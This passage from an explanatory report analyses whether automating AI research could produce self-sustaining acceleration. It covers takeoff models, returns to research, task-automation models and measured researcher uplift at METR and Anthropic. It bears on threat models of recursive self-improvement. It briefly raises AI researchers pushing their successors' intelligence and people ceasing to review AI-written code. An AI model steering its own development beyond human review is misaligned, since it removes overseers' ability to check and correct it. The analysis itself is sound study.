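Continued growth in chips would matter even if AI research could not sustain an acceleration by itself. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, which uses an r of 0.96 and a weight of one-third for labour, progress on fixed hardware would fade after full automation. But if the chips available for research kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they could support more experiments and more AI researchers. Growth in algorithmic efficiency would then eventually settle at about 5.4-fold a year, up from threefold at the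 start. This assumes that r stays constant and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 1.

### When better AI pays for more chips

Growth in the chip supply may depend on AI. A company with a more capable model earns more revenue, which it can spend on more chips to train a better model and do more research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop already operates within individual companies. It can continue without AI visibly affecting the whole economy, because a growing company can buy a larger share of the world's chips.

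Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this economic loop together with the effects of research in one field on research in others. For example, better software can help people design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this means each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

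If only algorithms can improve, growth accelerates when r is above 1. The general condition covers everything that accumulates, such as algorithms, training chips and research chips. It starts with a table in which each entry shows how much faster one of these would grow if another were 1% larger. The table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number calculated from all the entries, measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

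Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI companies. In simplified notation, their condition is

a + y · (t + x) > 1

The first term, a, is the strength of the loop through algorithms when hardware is fixed, and equals r after the deduction for limited compute. The rest of the expression is the economic loop, where y is the percentage by which output rises when AI capability rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues assume investment in chips rises in proportion to output. The two terms in brackets are the percentages by which capability rises when compute grows by 1%. The direct effect, t, comes from larger training runs and more data, and the indirect effect, x, comes from research that improves algorithms.

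With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, a is 0.32, which is far too low for algorithms alone to be enough. If capability means effective compute, t is 1 before counting any extra data, and x is 0.96. The condition then holds if y is above about 0.35, meaning that each 1% increase in effective compute brings in more than about 0.35% more money for chips.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while effective compute has grown about tenfold, which would put y at about 0.48. This is above the threshold, but it is a poor estimate of the loop's strength because some of the revenue growth comes from customers adopting existing AI, and outside investors pay for much of the companies' spending. Investors can provide money before a model has earned anything, and can withdraw it if they lose confidence.

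A company also can't outgrow the economy for long. Once AI spending is a large part of national output, y depends on how much AI adds to the whole economy, which has been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Their forecasts would be of little use if AI could soon do most jobs, but they show that the economic loop is still far from self-sustaining across the economy.

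Davidson and colleagues get much faster growth when they assume more automation. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

Ord's argument about generation times implies that output could not really become infinite, because nobody can build a chip factory in almost no time. Davidson and colleagues' result is more useful as a sign of how little automation outside software might be needed for growth to accelerate. It assumes that software research is fully automated at the start, so the six years are not a forecast from today.

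In another respect, the model may underestimate progress. Ord notes that AI in the model becomes more efficient, supplying more labour from the same chips, but never more intelligent. AI systems doing research could also try to make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that brought faster progress.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, although the figure for chip technology fits the high estimates of r in hardware. The loops with higher odds would generally take effect more slowly. Developers can run better software on existing chips almost immediately, while extra chip production has to wait for new factories.

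## What happens while AI can do only part of the research?

Most models of self-sustaining acceleration start from full automation, when AI can do every research task. For now, AI does some of the work and people do the rest, so the slower human part can limit how fast the research goes overall.

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work instant. If the rest takes as long as before, the project now takes ten days. That is ten times faster, and improving AI at the tasks it already does can't speed the project up further. To make the project a hundred times faster, AI would also have to do nine of the remaining ten days' work instantly. Most of the time saved comes before AI's work becomes instant. If AI did its 90 days of work only ten times as fast as the team, the project would take 19 days, which is already more than five times faster.

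### The task model

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, turns this idea into a model of whole economies and then applies it to research. In the model, production consists of many tasks. People do each task until it is automated, and then machines can do it. More of one task only partly makes up for less of another, so the weakest links limit total output.

The model builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and people spend a larger share of their money on whatever is still hard to produce. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over nearly every task, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

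For a company with L human researchers and AI labour equivalent to X researchers, the model gives

R = [α · (X/α)^ρ + (1−α) · (L/(1−α))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here R is research effort and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The company spreads its AI labour over those tasks and its people over the rest. The elasticity σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another, whereas earlier it described labour and experimental compute. With unlimited AI labour, research effort rises to a ceiling of

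L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is zero, no task can replace another, and automating 90% of the work raises the ceiling tenfold, as in the example. If σ is 0.5, the same automation raises the ceiling a hundredfold, because the company can replace some of the slow work with automated work. For example, it might analyse each experiment much more thoroughly so that people have to design fewer.

If AI automates some research tasks and automation then stops, research speeds up for a while, but long-run growth is unaffected as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of researchers per remaining task grows exponentially. This can sustain exponential growth in technology, but growth accelerates without limit only when AI does every task.

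That last result depends on σ being below 1. If σ is exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth can explode with only half the tasks automated in both research and the rest of the economy, provided new ideas raise output enough. How much the last human tasks matter therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research.

### Davidson's model of AI takeoff

Davidson (2023) used the same approach in an early formal model of AI takeoff. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Takeoff, defined this way, ends roughly where the step from human-level to superhuman AI begins.

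The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the more capable AI takes to train. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The evidence for this was weak. It included the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times larger, and the relationship between brain size and intelligence in people and chimpanzees.

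The speed of AI progress depends on how fast spending grows and how fast chips and algorithms improve, and all three speed up as AI takes over more of the work. Davidson assumed a σ of about 0.67 between tasks. Automating half of the tasks would then make research twice as fast if AI merely matched people's output on each task, and eight times as fast with unlimited AI labour. Automating three-quarters would make it between four and about 60 times as fast.

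With the best-guess inputs, takeoff would last about 12 years without any help from AI and about 5 years with it. The difference is not larger, even though research eventually becomes dozens of times faster in the model, because AI helps least at the beginning, when there is the most time to save. Suppose the share of work left to people falls steadily from 100% to zero as technology advances, and the pace of research is one divided by that share. The pace rises without limit towards the end, but the whole advance still takes half as long as it would without AI, and the first half of the advance takes up three-quarters of that time.

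The simulations show the same pattern. In the median results, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away. Davidson expected the next step, from AI that can do all cognitive tasks to superintelligence, to take less than a year, because by then AI would have multiplied the labour going into software research more than tenfold.

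When Davidson varied all the inputs, the median time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in software and hardware research was 4.3 years, and 80% of the simulations fell between 1.6 and 14.6 years. These figures are out of date in at least one respect, because Davidson assumed that people working without AI would double algorithmic efficiency only about every two and a half years, several times slower than the recent estimates for language models. The model also left out data as an input and any delay in putting new AI to use.

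One of its less obvious results, which doesn't depend on those numbers, is that a longer takeoff brings full automation sooner if the difficulty of full automation is held fixed. This is because weaker AI starts helping with research earlier.

### Why AI needs both more tasks and more labour

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research on fixed hardware and asks whether progress can accelerate before full automation. The usual growth model, which treats research as one quantity, implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of AI labour a chip supplies on those tasks.

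In Aghion and colleagues' model, the supply of machines grows with the economy, but if the number of chips is fixed, AI labour can increase only through greater efficiency. The table applies the formula to a company with 100 human researchers, using Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, and shows research effort measured in human researchers.

| AI labour on automated tasks | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
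|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 420 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 540 | 6,400 | 9,100 |
| Unlimited | 590 | 37,000 | 13 million |

If AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises research effort by less than a third. The company already gets plenty of AI's half of the work done, but the other half is limited by how much its 100 people can do, so making AI more efficient is not enough on its own to raise research effort much.

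Greater capability alone isn't enough, because it adds no workers. If a company has 100 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to 900 more, its research effort can't exceed that of 1,000 people, however many tasks AI can do. If the company used AI for more than 90% of the tasks, it would spread the AI so thinly that some people would be more useful going back to the automated ones. A company with a fixed workforce also can't sustain steady progress if ideas keep getting harder to find. Greater efficiency adds AI researchers, much as population growth adds human ones.

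Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. In the notation of the law of motion, where λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find, the two conditions are

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / [(1−σ)β] > 1

When AI technology improves by 1%, AI labour per chip rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people falls by μ%. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human work doubles for the same increase in effort. The lower of the two eventually determines the pace of progress.

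Progress can accelerate even though people always keep some of the tasks. In Aghion and colleagues' example, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining work each year, so growth is steady. In Tadepalli's model, faster AI progress also makes automation faster, so the share of tasks left to people can shrink quickly enough to stop holding research back.

### From time horizons to a share of tasks

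Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, which makes capability hard to measure. Anthropic has divided its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. This method measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the AI's time horizon and none longer. The automated share is the fraction of all working hours that people would spend on tasks below the horizon.

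Calculating it requires knowing how research time divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that, above four hours, task lengths follow a Pareto distribution:

share of work left to people ∝ (time horizon)^(−k)

Each doubling of the time horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, which makes the fraction 60%. If people still do half the work, their share falls to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

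The capability returns follow from growth rates that researchers have estimated:

capability returns = k · s · g_h / [(1−σ) · g_R]

The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives a growth rate, g_h, of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms, or about sevenfold. Some of this growth came from larger training runs, which a company with fixed hardware could not continue. The factor s is the share that came from better algorithms, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.46, using the estimates by Whitfill and colleagues. The growth rate of research staff, g_R, is 0.86. The formula gives

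1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Each doubling of cumulative research would reduce the human share of the work by a factor of about 2.5 and raise the ceiling on research effort 11-fold, when a doubling would be enough.

The efficiency returns are the same as Tadepalli's r of 1.07, so a reduction of about 6% would put them below the threshold.

### How often both conditions hold

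Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. In another 37% only capability is high enough, in 7% only efficiency is, and in 7% neither is. Tadepalli points out that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on how wide a range each input is given and on the model being right.

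The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more secure, because efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Efficiency is also the main reason the answer is so uncertain. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The baseline efficiency figure combines four estimates, one far below the others. The low estimate counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well in small and large models, which raised efficiency by about 9% a year. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. Tadepalli combines the estimates because the best single one, based on falling inference prices, comes from a small set of models over a short period.

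The case that capability returns exceed the threshold looks weaker in the simulations than in the baseline, because most of the range for k and for σ lies below the baseline values. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, so Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and allows anything from 0 to 0.83. If σ were zero, the capability returns would fall to about 1.35. If k were 0.52, the bottom of its range, they would be about 1.4. With both at their lowest, they would be about 0.54, well below the threshold.

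### Is a longer task a harder one?

Some long tasks seem hard. In one METR task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, programmers take about eight hours to speed up a program for testing financial trades by writing custom code for graphics chips. But a task can also be long because it has many easy steps, and a short task can need rare judgement. Choosing between two research directions may take an afternoon, and a wrong choice can waste months.

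An AI's success rate doesn't drop sharply at its time horizon, as GPT-5's mixed results on tasks close to its own horizon show. Even short tasks that an AI fails at can hold up research if they are essential. Only the growth rate of the time horizon enters the formula, and the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the choice of a 50% success rate makes little difference.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes research difficult. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy. The average task has about three of them, and none has more than eight. If AI is improving more slowly at messy work, the growth of its time horizon on these tasks overstates how fast it is taking over research.

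Data on long tasks are especially scarce. Tadepalli estimates k from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks that it believes take eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. Leaving out longer tasks makes them look rarer than they are, so the estimate of k is probably too high. Lowering the cutoff from four hours to one hour reduces k to 0.52. Each doubling of the time horizon would then automate 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%.

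AI has already reached the end of this range. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR estimated the time horizon of the model Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least" 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. Tadepalli's calculation therefore assumes that both the growth of time horizons and the distribution of task lengths continue in the same way beyond what has been measured.

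The fitted distribution also implies that existing AI can do an implausibly large share of the work. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in METR's sample. With k at 1.31, tasks longer than 16 hours would account for about 12%, so an AI with a 16-hour horizon could do 88% of the work, far more than the 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026. METR never meant its sample to show how researchers spend their time, and Tadepalli uses only the rate at which long tasks become rarer. But if the distribution is this wrong about the share of work AI can do, it may also be wrong about that rate.

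Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on how fast the human share of research falls. The share of work in which people did more than supervise at a high level fell from 99% to 74% between March and August, a pace that would halve it in a year. In Tadepalli's baseline, the human share falls by 92% a year. Using the slower rate in the formula gives capability returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The figures cover only one company over five months, and they describe what AI did, which may lag behind what it could do. Even so, they suggest that capability returns are closer to the threshold than 3.45.

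### What the model leaves out

The model omits experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Davidson's 2023 model included it by assigning some of the work in software research to physical compute, which neither people nor AI could replace.

Counting experimental compute as a research input raises the growth of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, which lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. The capability returns are still about 2.6. Fixing the supply of experimental compute would lower both returns further, by an amount that depends on how well labour can replace it. The 49% is therefore better read as how often AI labour could sustain an acceleration if experiments were not a constraint.

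Another omission has the opposite effect. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this as doing the same task more cheaply. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which is central to some other forecasts. The model also never reaches full automation, so it can't show how research might suddenly speed up when AI takes over the last human tasks.

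### Acceleration in narrow abilities

AI research could accelerate without AI improving equally fast at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to work.

AI tends to progress fastest where a computer can easily check the result, as in software, games and much of mathematics. Making an algorithm run faster is one such task. Deciding what a company should build, or learning to work in an unfamiliar setting, is much harder to check. More efficient training may do little to improve these abilities if they depend on data that is slow to collect.

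Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency improves them. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency at first improves broad capabilities by 0.5%, but later by only 0.25%. Algorithmic progress could then become twice as fast without broad capabilities improving any faster.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. In that case, AI that is superhuman in most fields could still be a long way off. But the acceleration may not stay narrow, because an AI working only on benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either would help in many other fields. The acceleration is most likely to stay narrow if the algorithms that AI finds are mostly small optimisations of existing methods.

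### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, AI will probably help more with some algorithms than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a growth spurt that looks at first like a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only the second. Overall efficiency, A, then depends on the efficiency of each process:

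1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes use equal resources at the start, making the second ten times as efficient makes the whole about 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement raises that to 1.98, and no improvement to the second process alone can make the whole more than twice as efficient. At the start, a 1% gain in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After a tenfold gain, another 1% adds only 0.09%. The feedback therefore weakens just as AI achieves its most impressive results, and the spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the first process too.

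A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go. AI may also run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and colleagues say many people have observed AI agents reaching diminishing returns when they optimise algorithms on their own. In an earlier model, Cunningham and Shetty compare this to picking apples when the pickers can reach only a certain height. More pickers soon strip the lower branches but can't reach the rest.

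Knowing which algorithms AI improves most would help to tell a brief speed-up from a lasting one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most with making inference (running finished models) cheaper, since a quick test shows whether a change works, and less with designing new architectures, which are expensive to test. Tadepalli finds that cheaper inference is also in the shortest supply. Research could therefore speed up considerably at first, as the same chips provided more AI labour, and then slow down as the easily tested savings ran out.

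## How much more do researchers get done with AI?

Published figures for how much AI already helps researchers range from a slowdown to an eightfold increase, largely because they measure different things. Suppose AI lets a researcher finish each coding task in a quarter of the time, so that speed on a single task rises fourfold. If the researcher spends as many hours coding as before, the amount of code also rises fourfold. Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what the researcher gets done, is smaller, because planning experiments and interpreting results take as long as before. If coding took up half of the researcher's time, uplift might be about two. The research speed-up, the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of AI progress as a whole, is smaller still, because progress also depends on computing power.

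### Speed on a single task

The best-known measurement is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers chose their own tasks and recorded how long each one took, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's models, but the developers' misjudgement still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

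METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR considers these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR asked had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the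 true gain was probably larger.

There are signs of this bias in the remaining data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had a speed-up of about 25%. These differences are modest, but they can't show how much AI would have helped with the tasks that developers withheld.

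Timing individual tasks also makes less sense once people run several AI agents at once. A developer who supervises three agents may take longer over each task and still finish more in a day. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives this as another reason the method no longer works. METR has considered randomly assigning each developer to work either with AI or without it throughout, but even more people would probably refuse to take part.

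Studying finished work avoids the recruitment problem. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, the models estimated that one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours. This suggests substantial help from AI, although the estimates are AI guesses and don't measure how useful the changes were.

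### What AI companies report about their staff

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures in *When AI builds itself*. It reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI agents. It gives the starting point as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another, but this probably matters little because output per person was flat until the end of 2024. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

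Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks this was also somewhat too high, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

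METR had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It objected to the number of people surveyed, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence about the model.

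The March poll covered only projects that people would have done anyway, so it avoids counting work that nobody needed. Respondents still had to imagine working without AI, which gets harder the longer they have relied on it. One Anthropic employee, for example, had written no code for about five months.

When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

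Other companies have said less. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. These statements show how widely staff use AI, but not how much more they get done.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR worked out what researcher uplift the eightfold figure implies. The simplest version of the calculation treats research as a combination of coding and all other work:

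research output = code^θ × other work^(1−θ)

Here θ is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and people do the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of M^θ. Kwa sets θ at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, which gives

uplift = 8^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, so it assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, this time between coding and other research work. Kwa repeated the calculation with other values, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

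| σ | Gain in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is similar whether σ is low or high. If σ is low, extra code helps little without more of the other work. Researchers would then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, and most of their former coding time would be free for other work. If σ is high, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend nearly all their time coding and a smaller gain in speed produces the same amount of code.

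The close agreement is partly a coincidence. σ barely affects the uplift when the amount of code rises by a factor near 7.4, and the eightfold rise is close to that. If code had risen 20-fold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.4 at a σ of 0.5 and 6.0 at a σ of 2.

The share of time researchers spent coding before AI affects uplift much more, and nobody has published it. With σ at 1, uplift is 2 if that share was a third and about 4.3 if it was 70%.

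Kwa's calculation also gives some evidence about σ. If coding and other work could not replace each other at all, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, because even with instant coding they could only double their other work. Kwa thinks that AI has sped up coding by a factor of less than 23 and that Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17% of their time on it, so σ should be at least 0.5. This fits Tadepalli's figure of 0.61 and would rule out the lowest values in Tadepalli's simulations. But the inference fails if people write a lot of code that research doesn't need.

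So far, the calculation assumes that AI speeds up all coding equally. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick charting script, than with the code for a large training run. In Kwa's second model, the speedup for high-stakes code is therefore only the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If researchers had split their coding time equally between the two kinds, AI would have to make low-stakes coding about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. Uplift would then be about 2.5, or between 2.33 and 2.66 for other plausible splits.

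### How much of the extra code is useful?

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate but calls it sketchy because it comes from only ten developers and older models. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08 in the model with two kinds of code.

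Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than a factor of two in the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so the later increase should mostly reflect additional work. Kwa concedes that people who no longer have time to read the code may let it become bloated.

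The extra work people do with AI may not be worth much. Staff at METR now use AI to make things they would never have made by hand, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so counting them as four years of research would exaggerate the uplift.

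The model accounts for some of this by assuming that each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before. But it also assumes that people stop coding when something else would be more useful. They may keep coding because working with AI is fun or because the company encourages it. They may also misjudge what is useful, as the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was saving them time.

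Several of these problems together could change the conclusion. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the true increase is nearer 2.5-fold than eightfold. Uplift would then be only about 1.6.

The first estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning or writing up results. If AI made people even 1.3 times as productive at these tasks, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5 and thinks the uplift is probably above 2. The evidence that researchers get more done with AI is convincing, but the exact number depends on a guess about how they used to spend their time and on a count of lines of code whose usefulness nobody outside Anthropic can check.

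### From uplift to research speed-up

Even researchers who get 2.83 times as much done still have the same chips for their experiments. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, to calculate how much faster research would go:

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

This is the speedup in algorithmic progress alone. Under Greenblatt's split of progress between algorithms and larger training runs, overall progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. The table applies the same steps to the other uplift estimates.

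| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer of Anthropic's staff | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Eight times the code, taken at face value | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Rush's discounts for wordy and low-value code | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

All these gains are smaller if the labour exponent is lower. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of one-third, an uplift of 2.83 would make algorithmic progress only 1.4 times as fast.

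The calculation helps to reconcile two of Anthropic's statements. In April 2026, shortly after its staff had reported a fourfold gain, the company said that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that the company was describing the research speed-up, which can be below two even when uplift is well above two. By Greenblatt's rule, research would go twice as fast only at an uplift of about 3.5, and Kwa thinks AI would have to do more than 90% of the coding to produce that uplift. The staff's median answer would mean that AI had slightly more than doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, which is another reason to think the answer was too high. The April statement is now out of date, since METR has found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at about twice their earlier rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in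 2027*.

Threshold rules that count only AI's contribution can also miss much of a company's acceleration. Kwa gives an example in which uplift reaches 3.5 while research compute grows eightfold in two years. AI labour alone would double the pace of research, but AI labour and the added compute together would make it about five times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

### Which research tasks does AI do?

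Another way to measure AI's contribution is to list the tasks of AI research and ask how many of them AI can do. Epoch AI drew up a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, based on a literature review and brainstorming, and used its own judgement to rate how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Favaro and Wright (2026) describe a longer list from Anthropic, with 378 categories, and report that AI did 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work under only high-level supervision in August 2026. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026).

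That share is a poor measure of uplift. It was only 1% in March, when staff already reported producing four times as much and were merging almost six times as much code as before. If AI had helped only with the work it led, the gain would have been about 1%. Even in August, when the share was 26%, doing that work instantly would have made a project of fixed size only about 1.35 times as fast if people got no help with the rest. Most of the uplift so far must therefore come from AI's help with tasks that people still direct. The share is more useful as a sign of how close AI is to working without people.

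AI performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

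Claude has also done well on a more open-ended project, which tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

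The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next, showing it only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

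Some technical work also remains difficult for AI. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Faster coding has moved the bottleneck to the work that people still do. Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes, and its staff have more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. Claude also does some of the reviewing. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. If AI became reliable enough for people to stop checking most of its code, researchers could get considerably more done even without AI writing code any faster. Choosing which of the extra ideas deserve scarce computing time would still take judgement.

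## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

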